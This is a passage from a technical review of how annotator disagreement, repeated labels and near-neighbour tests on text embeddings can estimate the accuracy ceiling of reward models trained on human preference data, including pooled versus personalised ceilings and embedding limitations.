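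Qu and colleagues checked their assumption by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted 59.4% and observed 59.0%, but the opposite assumption fits equally well. Suppose experts were unanimous on 48% of comparisons, evenly split between two options on 39%, and evenly split among all three options on 13%. Two experts would still agree at the same rate, and all three experts would agree on 59.0% of comparisons, but the ceiling would be 71.7%.

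They also applied their correction to the wrong kind of label. Their scoring method matched 60.29% of the labels, which they converted into 68.9% agreement with the right answers. The conversion applies to labels from single experts, but these labels were majority votes with a clear winner. Under their own assumptions, about 98% of those majority labels would be right, so agreement with the right answers would be about 61%.

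In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, with five judging each comparison. *TASTE* puts the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%, the average share of votes for the more popular design. A small model trained on the data reached 61.1%. However, five people voting at random would produce an average majority share of 68.8%, because each vote is counted in the majority it is compared with. Correcting for this with the five-vote formula gives a ceiling between 58.6% and 69.1% for a new designer's label, so the model may have been much closer to the ceiling than it seemed.

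*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses agreement between annotators to put an upper bound on their accuracy against the unobserved true labels. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. When agreement between different annotators is 71.4%, the bound is 84.5% for a large panel and 90.0% for a panel of three.

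### How much the choice of estimator matters

Inoshita tested how much a ceiling estimate depends on the statistical method when the votes stay the same. The main dataset was GoEmotions, which has about 58,000 online comments, labelled by an average of 3.4 annotators each. Inoshita grouped the emotion labels into seven classes. A public classifier had an error rate of 38.8% against labels from randomly chosen annotators, and Inoshita wanted to know what share of that error no model could remove.

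If the same votes set the ceiling and score the classifier, chance agreement among them affects both. Inoshita therefore divided each comment's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. When the number of annotators was odd, the extra one went to the first group, which still averaged only 2.3 people per comment.

Inoshita then estimated the ceiling in several ways. The simplest uses the share of votes outside the most popular class, which extends the minority share to seven classes. A second method, mixture empirical Bayes, estimates from the whole dataset how votes are usually distributed, including which emotions people confuse, and combines that with each comment's own votes. The third, NSB (Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek), was designed to estimate entropy from few observations. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a label is.

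Fano's inequality links entropy to error. If a label has entropy H and K possible values, any predictor's error rate e must satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. Suppose annotators split evenly between two of the seven emotions. The entropy is 1 bit, and the inequality requires an error rate of at least 15%, but the true minimum is 50%. Inoshita therefore used the exact Bayes error for the main results and kept the Fano bound as a cross-check. With two classes the inequality gives exactly the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), so it adds nothing for preference labels. Entropy estimates also suffer from small panels. With seven equally likely emotions and three votes, the simple estimate is 1.5 bits below the true value of 2.8.

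Inoshita also tried to remove careless labels, using a model that assumes each annotator usually reports a real judgement and otherwise picks a label at random. The model estimates how often each annotator picks at random.

| Estimator | Share of the classifier's error called irreducible |
|---|---|
| Minority share, careless labels removed | 39% |
| Minority share, all votes | about 52% |
| Empirical Bayes and NSB, with or without careless labels | 90–103% |

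The classifier and the votes are the same in every row. If two annotators choose the same emotion for a comment, everyone else might choose it too, or only 60% might. The minority share method counts the comment as unanimous, while the other two methods allow for the second possibility. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor. Inoshita treats such a figure as a warning that the estimated Bayes error is too high or that test labels leaked into training.

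Inoshita tested the methods on simulated datasets with a known Bayes error of 26.1%. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points and, in brackets, how often its 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| Method | Three votes per item | Five votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Minority share | −7.2 (0%) | −4.4 (0%) |
| Empirical Bayes | +0.1 (75%) | +0.3 (89%) |
| NSB | +6.4 (0%) | +4.0 (0%) |

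Empirical Bayes did best, but the simulated data came from the family of distributions it assumes, and its accuracy on real votes depends on that assumption. The confidence intervals of the other two methods never contained the true value, because resampling the comments doesn't correct a bias that affects every comment.

The 39% figure is probably far too low. In simulations with as few votes as GoEmotions, the procedure estimated that 37.5% of labels were careless when the true rate was 21.2%. It treated real ambiguity as carelessness and estimated the Bayes error at 21.6% when the true value was 37.3%. Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds under the most cautious estimator and settings. Only one claim met that standard, that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible.

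The classifiers' results lend some support to the higher estimates. Four fine-tuned models had error rates between 38.2% and 41.9%, and the largest did no better than two of the smaller ones. One would expect this near the ceiling, but similar models trained on the same data could also share a weakness.

Estimates should vary less for preference data with five votes, because there are only two classes. For a dataset of offensive posts with five yes/no votes each, the minority share was 17.3% and the highest corrected estimate was 21.2%. For irony, the figures were 20.6% and 26.1%. But under the five-vote formula, a minority share of 17.3% is compatible with any Bayes error from 18.4% to 27.7%, so the uncorrected figure is too low and the true error could exceed even the highest corrected estimate.

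### Costs, and the near-neighbour reply

Supporters of near-neighbour methods can reply that most preference datasets have only one label per comparison. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues note that this is true of the training data for HPSv2 and HPSv3, two collections of preferences between images. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison, which ruled out many public datasets and most of the comparisons in one dataset it did use. MultiPref has four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons, but *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four at random for its training set, to imitate ordinary data collection.

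Collecting second labels later is hard because the original annotators may have left and a new group may judge differently. Suppose the original annotators would prefer the first response 90% of the time and the new ones 70%. An old label and a new one would differ 34% of the time, while labels from two of the original annotators would differ only 18% of the time. Screening can also change the annotator population. Lv and colleagues admitted only annotators who matched at least 80% of the researchers' own labels on 20 practice pairs. A near-neighbour estimate avoids a change of annotators because it uses the original labels.

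The price of repeated labels depends on how long each judgement takes. At the 1.5 cents Jigsaw paid per judgement, 1,000 extra labels would cost $15. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues paid about $90 an hour, or roughly 60 cents per comparison of two images, so 1,000 would cost $600. Lv and colleagues asked their experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of reports. At $90 an hour, 1,000 such judgements would cost $15,000 to $22,500, which is less than 5% of the $500,000 Lambert gives for a smaller data contract.

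Suppose a developer has 50,000 comparisons with one label each and can afford 1,000 more labels. Relabelling 1,000 random comparisons once gives an estimate of D with a standard error of √(D(1 − D)/1,000). If D is 0.27, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3 points. A margin of 1 point would take about 7,600 labels. The sample must be random, because relabelling only the comparisons that look doubtful would make the estimate of D too high.

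The developer could instead collect three extra labels on each of 333 comparisons. The standard error of D would rise only slightly, to about 1.5 or 1.6 points, and the developer could measure how often the four votes split 2–2. But with 333 comparisons, a 2–2 rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so it would not narrow the range for the ceiling much. The plan would be more attractive with a larger budget.

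Research on other uses of repeated labels is mixed on whether to collect more labels per item or label more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well some annotators' votes predict the rest of the panel's. On IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech, one additional vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the next by only 0.221. In all 15 budget settings, spreading the labels across more items beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which simulates tests between two models, the better plan depended on the metric. More items helped when the metric counted the items on which each model was closer, while more ratings per item helped when it measured the average size of the errors.

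Using the same 1,000 labels for new comparisons would barely improve a near-neighbour estimate. In ten dimensions, making the dataset 2% larger reduces the typical squared distance between neighbours by only 0.4%. Relabelling existing comparisons can measure the error this distance causes. If near neighbours gave a disagreement rate of 0.33 and the relabelled comparisons gave 0.27, the developer would know that distance was adding roughly 3 to 9 percentage points to the near-neighbour rate, provided the new annotators judged as the old ones did.

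## The case that disagreement is not noise

Near-neighbour tests and repeated labels both estimate how often two randomly drawn annotators would differ. Some researchers argue that this rate doesn't limit what a model can learn, because a model given the annotator's identity can predict the labels of people with consistent preferences. If they are right, a dataset has at least two ceilings, depending on whether the model is given that identity.

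### Pooled and conditional ceilings

Suppose every comparison is between a brief answer and a long one, and 70% of annotators always prefer the brief answer while the other 30% always prefer the long one. A model that sees only the text does best by always choosing the brief answer, which matches 70% of the labels. If it is also told which group the annotator belongs to, it can match all of them.

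Let p(x, a) be the probability that annotator a gives comparison x the label 1, so p(x) is its average over annotators. The pooled ceiling, 70% here, is the accuracy ceiling computed from p(x). The conditional ceiling, 100% here, is computed the same way from p(x, a), averaging over annotators as well as comparisons. It can't be lower than the pooled ceiling, because a model that is given the annotator's identity can ignore it.

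Ashiya and Malik state the identity behind this in their work on cosmic rays. An added input lowers the smallest achievable squared error by exactly the mean squared change it makes in the best prediction. For 0/1 labels, that smallest error is the noise variance, so

noise variance given x − noise variance given x and a = average of (p(x, a) − p(x))².

The error y − p(x) is the sum of y − p(x, a) and p(x, a) − p(x). For any comparison and annotator, the first part averages zero, so the product of the two parts also averages zero and their mean squares add. In the example, knowing the group moves the prediction from 0.7 to 1 for 70% of labels and from 0.7 to 0 for the rest. The mean squared change is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is all of the pooled noise variance.

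An input can lower the noise variance without raising the accuracy ceiling. Suppose half of the annotators choose the brief answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time. Knowing which half an annotator belongs to lowers the noise variance from 0.1875 to 0.165, but the brief answer is still the best guess for everyone, so the ceiling stays at 75%. Knowing the annotator's identity raises the ceiling only if some annotators usually choose the answer that is less popular overall.

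### What a near-neighbour test measures

The Gamma test chooses neighbours by their text, so in the brief-or-long example two neighbours' labels usually come from different people. Those people belong to different groups with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. The intercept is half of that, 0.21, and the optimistic end of the range for the ceiling is 70%. More data or a better text embedding would not change this, because the test averages over annotators.

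Near-neighbour disagreement can underestimate the noise variance for randomly drawn annotators if the text reveals who the annotator is, because two neighbouring comparisons may then come from the same person. This could happen in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reports that PRISM participants started their own conversations.

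A developer can estimate how much of the disagreement annotator identity explains by rerunning the test with annotator features added to each vector, or by accepting only neighbours labelled by the same group of annotators. The drop in the intercept estimates the average of (p(x, a) − p(x))². In the example, the intercept would fall from 0.21 to zero.

The second run has fewer candidates for each neighbour. For a group that supplied 30% of the data, the typical squared distance to the nearest neighbour rises by about 27% in ten dimensions. This adds bias to the second estimate and makes identity appear to explain less than it does. A developer can correct for this by shuffling group memberships among annotators and rerunning the test. The shuffled groups are equally sparse but carry no information, so the gap between the shuffled and real runs is a fairer estimate of how much identity explains.

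The test is much harder to run on individual annotators. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used 26,876 PRISM comparisons from 1,391 people, about 19 each. In ten dimensions, the nearest match from the same person would typically be about four times as far away, in squared distance, as the nearest match from anyone. The method therefore works better for a few large groups, and a small drop in the intercept shows only that the chosen grouping explains little.

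### Where the view comes from

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked roughly 50 people for each pair of sentences how likely one was to be true, given the other. They wanted to know whether the answers scattered around one value, as they would if annotators were making random errors about a single right answer. After removing unreliable annotators, they had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They held out ten ratings per pair and fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to the rest.

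For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-out ratings better, so the splits were not due to chance in one sample. More context didn't reduce the disagreement. In a follow-up, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when annotators saw single words to 0.56 when they saw whole paragraphs, although this may be partly because longer texts demand more attention.

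This is good evidence that p(x) can be far from 0 or 1 for reasons other than carelessness. It doesn't show that we could predict which side a particular person will take, because the ratings would also have two stable peaks if every annotator were torn between two readings and picked one at random.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave this view its usual name. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as attention slips. Plank also asks researchers to publish every annotator's label, along with background information where they can do so responsibly. These records are needed to estimate a conditional ceiling.

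*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, later extended the argument to preference data. It concluded that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements examined. Ordinary reward models scored one response above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's label. A model that predicted a distribution of rewards was better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. It predicted where annotators would disagree, which is information about p(x), but not which response each annotator would prefer.

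Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". They tested this idea on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels matched 72.6% of held-out helpfulness labels, while one trained on both kinds matched 68.2%. They also trained models to estimate the share of variation in response scores that the text explains, which was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The hidden context here was the instruction given to annotators, and the two instructions often conflict. The experiment therefore shows that pooling labels can hide differences in instructions, but not that annotators' identities matter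 as much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why a score at the pooled ceiling can be a poor goal. They describe a college admissions chatbot for students. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so training on everyone's choices teaches it to leave the grants out, even though a minority badly needs that information. Similarly, in the brief-or-long example, a model at the pooled ceiling mispredicts every label from the 30% who want long answers.

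### Which differences between people matter

PRISM records who gave each rating and includes a survey of that person's preferences. *PEARL* (2026) reports that users' average ratings varied widely across 1,395 PRISM users, with a standard deviation of 11.5 on a scale of 1 to 100. This variation does not necessarily show stable differences in preference, because a generous rater and a strict one may still prefer the same response.

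Raj gave each of 1,394 PRISM raters a separate formula for converting a reward model's score into a rating. Each formula had its own slope and intercept, which Raj pulled towards the average to avoid overfitting. The typical error in predicted ratings fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, but accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34% because a formula with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher.

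Identity could change which of two responses an annotator prefers if it affects how they react to particular content, but not if it only makes them stricter overall. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for content-specific effects in datasets of harmful language, using a statistical model that gave every annotator and every text its own baseline. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no trait such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of trait and text did. In one dataset, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones.

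A rater's demographic group is often a poor substitute for information about the individual. Of the six traits Raj tested, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the raters' formulas, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in their starting points. The amount of disagreement also doesn't indicate how well demographics predict it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a toxicity dataset and a safety dataset with similarly low agreement, 0.27 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators' demographics predicted the toxicity ratings strongly but the safety ratings only weakly.

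### What personalised reward models gain

A personalised reward model adjusts its scores to the user, usually by learning from that user's earlier choices. If stable tastes cause much of the disagreement, such a model should beat a shared model trained on the same data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested this on PRISM and on Reddit TLDR, a set of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Its method starts with the same weights for every user and adjusts them with a few of that user's choices. The table gives average accuracy over 20 random splits of the users.

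| Dataset | Users | Shared model | Personalised, same embeddings | Personalised, newer embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,287 | 64.4% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons per user | 40 | 67.8% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons per user | 40 | 68.1% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

With the same embeddings, personalisation added about half a point on PRISM and about one point on Reddit TLDR. The larger gains in the last column come partly from better embeddings. None of the six other personalised methods beat the shared model on PRISM.

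Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found even less. Their model combines one set of weights for the whole population with a correction for each user. They tested it on 200 users of Community Alignment, a newer preference dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. Deleting the corrections changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The corrections helped no more for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a model fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a model fitted to someone else.

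Eldagla and colleagues also checked that the method could detect personal tastes. When they planted opposite preferences for two groups of users in PRISM's real embeddings, models fitted to individuals reached 88% accuracy, against 57% for a shared model. That rules out a simple failure of the method, but the planted tastes were strong and had the form the method assumes. They accept that it could miss tastes that are weaker or work differently, such as wanting brevity only on some topics.

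Gains may also be small because annotators rarely compare responses on which they would predictably differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries sets of responses designed to express different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. Ordinary sampling rarely produces such sets. Among four responses drawn from one language model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

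The conditional ceiling therefore depends on which responses are compared as well as who compares them. If both responses are long, a person's lasting preference for brevity can't help predict the label. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more diverse sampling to build Community Alignment, but Eldagla and colleagues still found no gain there, so similar responses can't be the whole explanation.

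Some larger reported gains are poor evidence about real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personalised models on three widely used benchmarks whose users are all constructed or simulated, so the differences between users are predictable by design. Eldagla and colleagues traced the very high accuracy of an earlier method, LoRe, to a formatting bug. The software stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

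A personalised model may gain little over a shared model even if the conditional ceiling is high, since both models may be far from their ceilings. It may also gain without the ceiling having risen because, as Ashiya and Malik point out for added inputs in general, an input may just make the task easier to learn. The clearest evidence that the ceiling rose would be a personalised model that scored above a reliable estimate of the pooled ceiling.

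### What identity cannot remove

Many systems have to give everyone the same answer. If a company trains one reward model for all its users, or a benchmark doesn't show who gave each label, the model cannot use the annotator's identity. The pooled ceiling applies to these systems, while the conditional ceiling applies to an assistant that remembers a user's earlier choices.

Even the conditional ceiling is below 100% if people contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Near-ties probably don't explain all of these reversals, because the researchers had selected pairs with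 substantial differences.

If the two answers are independent draws from the same person's label probability, the within-person disagreement rate is 0.32. The earlier formula then puts the conditional ceiling between 68% and 80%, even for a model given all lasting information about the person. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 79%, and having only ten participants adds more uncertainty. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the study did not count as agreement. On the other hand, participants who remembered their first answers would seem more consistent than they were.

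Annotation consistency varies with the task. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), which studies the subjective question of what research papers contribute, two rounds of human annotation agreed on the top choice for 74% of 50 papers. People seem more consistent when they describe a text than when they choose which one they prefer. When annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) re-rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, no rating changed by more than one point.

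Inconsistency lowers both ceilings. Suppose the annotators in the brief-or-long example follow their taste only 80% of the time. Two labels from the same person would then match 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest. The pooled ceiling would fall from 70% to 62% and the conditional ceiling from 100% to 80%.

A developer can directly measure how much annotator identity contributes to the noise by having both the original annotator and somebody else label the same comparisons again. Half the difference between the two disagreement rates equals the average of (p(x, a) − p(x))², which can be estimated this way without an embedding or annotator features. In the example with inconsistent annotators, different people would disagree on 47% of comparisons and the same person on 32%, so identity would explain about 0.076 of the noise variance of 0.236. The three-day retest gives only the same-person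 rate, because its participants judged responses to their own questions and nobody else judged the same pairs.

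## Whether text data meet the continuity and density assumptions

Unlike an estimate from repeated labels, a near-neighbour estimate assumes continuity and density. Continuity means that comparisons close to each other have similar label probabilities, and density means that the dataset contains such close comparisons. Evans proved convergence for smooth functions of numerical inputs that fill their region well, but the Gamma test has failed on a measurement with 32 numbers. There is reason to doubt both assumptions for text, because embeddings contain far more than 32 numbers and a single word can decide which of two responses is better.

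### Continuity as a question of steepness

Text always satisfies continuity in the literal sense. There are only finitely many texts of any given length, so their embeddings are separate points, and a smooth function can take any values at separate points. In practice, the estimate depends on how much p(x) changes over the distance to a typical neighbour. If p(x) goes from near 0 to near 1 within that distance, neighbours will have conflicting labels even though annotators agree about each comparison.

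The Gamma test's fitted line does not correct this, because it removes only the disagreement that grows with distance. Suppose annotators are unanimous on every comparison, so the noise variance is zero, but for each neighbour rank from first to tenth, 10% of comparisons have a different label from their neighbour. The line is then flat, and the estimated noise variance is 0.05.

Chen and Shah point out that smoothness is hard to check on a real dataset. The guarantees for nearest-neighbour methods depend on constants that describe how fast the function changes, and a user can rarely estimate them. The evidence for text is therefore indirect and comes mostly from tests of whether embeddings separate texts that people would judge differently.

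### Small edits that reverse a preference

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of responses that differ by a subtle error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that presents Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but the reward fell only to 4.47. The benchmark is still in use, for instance in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

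Embedding models have similar trouble with negation. Researchers usually measure how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding the words "very well" to a long sentence about research grants produced a similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

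Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether a range of embedding models place a sentence closer to its own negation than to a second sentence, which people had already rated for how close its meaning was to the first. When people had rated the second sentence as very different, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases. When they had rated it as roughly similar, the negation was still closer in 51.57%. When the second sentence was nearly a paraphrase, it was closer than the negation in 77.25% of cases. A dataset dense enough to contain near-paraphrases would therefore suffer less from this problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to training, because embedding models learn what words mean from the surrounding text, and a sentence and its negation have nearly the same surroundings.

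Embeddings also capture differences between numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differ only in the number. They counted how often the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer's embedding than to the wrong one's. Thirteen embedding models were right 54% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. The best result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8, and four-digit numbers averaged 50%.

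Such pairs also arise when researchers don't write them to be difficult. *RM-Bench* built its mathematics and code pairs by sampling several responses from GPT-4o and keeping one correct and one incorrect. Preference datasets built by sampling one model on such tasks will contain similar pairs.

The label probability p is steepest when two responses are nearly identical. Swapping the responses turns their difference vector z into −z and p into 1 − p, so a smooth p must be near one half when z is near zero. Nearly identical responses have a z near zero, since two embeddings of length one are only 0.2 apart at a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.63 at a similarity of 0.8. But if one wrong digit determines the label for every annotator, p goes from 1 to 0 over the distance of 0.4 between z and −z.

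Refusals cause another kind of label reversal. *RM-Bench* includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and dangerous ones, such as how to make a bomb. The better response answers the harmless question and refuses the dangerous one. In both comparisons, the difference vector runs mainly from a refusal to an answer, so they may be close neighbours with opposite labels. Adding the prompt's embedding to the vector helps only if that embedding separates the two kinds of question.

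These examples count against continuity only if annotators notice the difference, because p(x) describes the choices annotators make. If most of them skim past "entanglement", p stays close to one half and does not jump. The people who checked the chat examples for *RM-Bench* were looking for the planted errors, which is easier than spotting an error while choosing a preferred response. Minimal edits should therefore be a bigger problem for continuity when labels come from a program or an answer key than when they come from hurried annotators.

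### What embedding distance captures

Near-neighbour methods also have difficulty with preferences because a preference depends on how two responses differ, while the distance between embeddings depends heavily on what the responses have in common.

In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used embedding models to retrieve arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models they tested, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but on the wrong side. They also deleted words from the query one at a time and measured the change in similarity. About 75% of the total change came from the words of the claim, and the rest came from the instruction that specified the side.

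Sharing a prompt also makes responses more similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. They attribute much of the reported sameness to "the shared geometry of answering the same prompt". Human writing shows the same pattern. In *A Decade of News Forum Interactions* (2025), comments were on average most similar to their replies, followed by comments in the same thread, comments under the same article, and unrelated comments.

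Suppose two responses to the same prompt have a similarity of 0.8 and responses to different prompts have a similarity of zero. If a developer joins the two response vectors end to end, the squared distance between two comparisons on different prompts is 4. Only 0.4 of that, or 10%, comes from how the two responses in each comparison differ, and the rest comes from what they share. A neighbour search on these vectors would therefore mostly match comparisons by topic.

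Subtracting the vectors removes the shared part, but the remaining difference still mixes content with wording and style. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether distance follows preference once these are separated. They took people's written opinions on public issues and had a language model write two versions of each, one that kept the stance but changed the wording and one that reversed the stance but kept most of the wording. The table shows how often the version with the same stance was closer to the original. It also gives each model's score on ordinary data, where the task was to identify which of two statements a participant had rated more favourably.

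| Embedding model | Ordinary statements | Rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Zhu and colleagues used the last model to estimate label errors in safety data. Its low score here does not undermine their results, because topic and vocabulary may be strong evidence of whether a comment is toxic, even though they are weaker evidence of which of two answers on the same topic is better.

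The ordinary data are more encouraging, because participants approved of the statements most similar to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar ones. People who share a view often use similar words, so distance can be informative even if it mostly reflects wording. The Gamma test requires only that correlation between wording and views, provided it holds among close neighbours.

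Blair and colleagues also found that the embeddings contain more information about preferences than plain distance captures. For each topic, they left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to learn a linear map from its vectors to 20 dimensions. Distance in this smaller space correctly predicted 77.6% of preferences on ordinary statements and 81.1% on the rewritten ones. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 dimensions, and a non-linear map did worse. Preferences on one topic therefore seem to vary fairly smoothly along a modest number of dimensions.

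A developer could learn such a map before running the Gamma test, but it would have to come from separate labels. Otherwise the map would place comparisons close together partly because their noisy labels happened to match, and the noise estimate would be too low. The method would also then require training. Retraining the embedding model on general examples avoids the need for votes on each topic, but the results are mixed. Blair and colleagues raised sentence-T5-XL to 80.0% on the rewritten statements, but all-mpnet-base-v2 reached only 27.4%. Sparacino and colleagues cut the rate of wrong-side arguments from 39.7% to 2%, but on another set of arguments, retraining raised the rate of retrieving arguments about the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%.

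### How far away the neighbours are

Even if p(x) is smooth, the dataset must be large enough for comparisons to have close neighbours. With M comparisons in m dimensions, the squared distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as M^(−2/m), because the volume of a region grows as the m-th power of its radius. The first column of results below gives this factor for 100,000 comparisons. The factor is only a relative measure, because the actual distance also depends on how widely the data are spread.

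| Dimensions, m | M^(−2/m) for M = 100,000 | Data needed to halve the squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.056 | 16 times as much |
| 10 | 0.10 | 32 times |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1,024 times |
| 50 | 0.63 | 34 million times |
| 768 | 0.97 | 4 × 10^115 times |

In eight dimensions, nearest neighbours among 100,000 comparisons are much closer together than two comparisons drawn at random. In 768 independent dimensions, a comparison's nearest neighbour would be almost as far away as any other comparison, and no realistic amount of data would change that.

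### Extrapolating from a narrow range

The Gamma test is meant to tolerate some distance between neighbours, because it extrapolates its fitted line to zero distance. In high dimensions, however, all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, which leaves little range over which to fit the line. Liitiäinen and colleagues' formula for the average distance to the k-th neighbour implies that, for data spread evenly in m dimensions, the mean squared distance to neighbour k + 1 is 1 + 2/(mk) times that to neighbour k. The second neighbour's mean squared distance is therefore twice the first's when m = 2, but only 0.26% larger when m = 768.

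The next table applies this to a test with ten neighbours. The third column gives the gap between zero and the first point, divided by the width of the range the ten points cover. The last column gives the error in the intercept as a multiple of the error in a single average, assuming the ten averages have independent random errors of equal size.

| Dimensions, m | Tenth squared distance ÷ first | Gap to zero ÷ fitted range | Error in the intercept |
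|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1.12 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| 768 | 1.007 | 135 | 145 |

With 100,000 comparisons and neighbours that disagree 30% of the time, each average has a standard error of about 0.0007. The intercept's standard error would be about 0.003 in 20 dimensions, which is tolerable. In 768 dimensions it would be about 0.1, which is large because the noise variance can only lie between 0 and 0.25.

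Using more neighbours helps little. In 20 dimensions, going from 10 neighbours to 50 raises the ratio of the farthest neighbour's squared distance to the nearest's only from 1.3 to 1.55, and the extra neighbours are further away.

At intermediate dimensions, the shape of the curve is a bigger worry than random error. Suppose the noise variance is 0.135 and half the labels are 1, so half the disagreement rate between unrelated comparisons is 0.25. Let half the disagreement rate at squared distance δ be

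0.135 + 0.115 × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₁)),

where δ₁ is the mean squared distance to the nearest neighbour. In 50 dimensions, the curve bends away from a straight line by less than 0.0001 across the ten fitted points, far less than the random error in each. The line would look like an excellent fit and meet the axis at about 0.17. The developer would report a disagreement rate of 34%, when the true rate is 27%. Nothing in the fitted points could show the mistake, because the curve does most of its bending closer to zero, where there are no data.

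### The intrinsic dimension of text

Supporters of near-neighbour methods reply that m should be the intrinsic dimension of the data, not the length of the embedding vector. If embeddings lie near a ten-dimensional surface, the row for m = 10 applies even if each vector has thousands of numbers.

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. It used TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its first and second nearest neighbours. The closer the two distances are, the higher the estimated dimension. The embedding models accept an instruction that describes the task, and the estimates varied greatly with the instruction.

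| Instruction | gte-Qwen2 (3,584 numbers) | E5-mistral (4,096) | SFR-2 (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 10.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Classification | 22.0 | 22.3 | 37.0 |
| Judging similarity | 38.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 |
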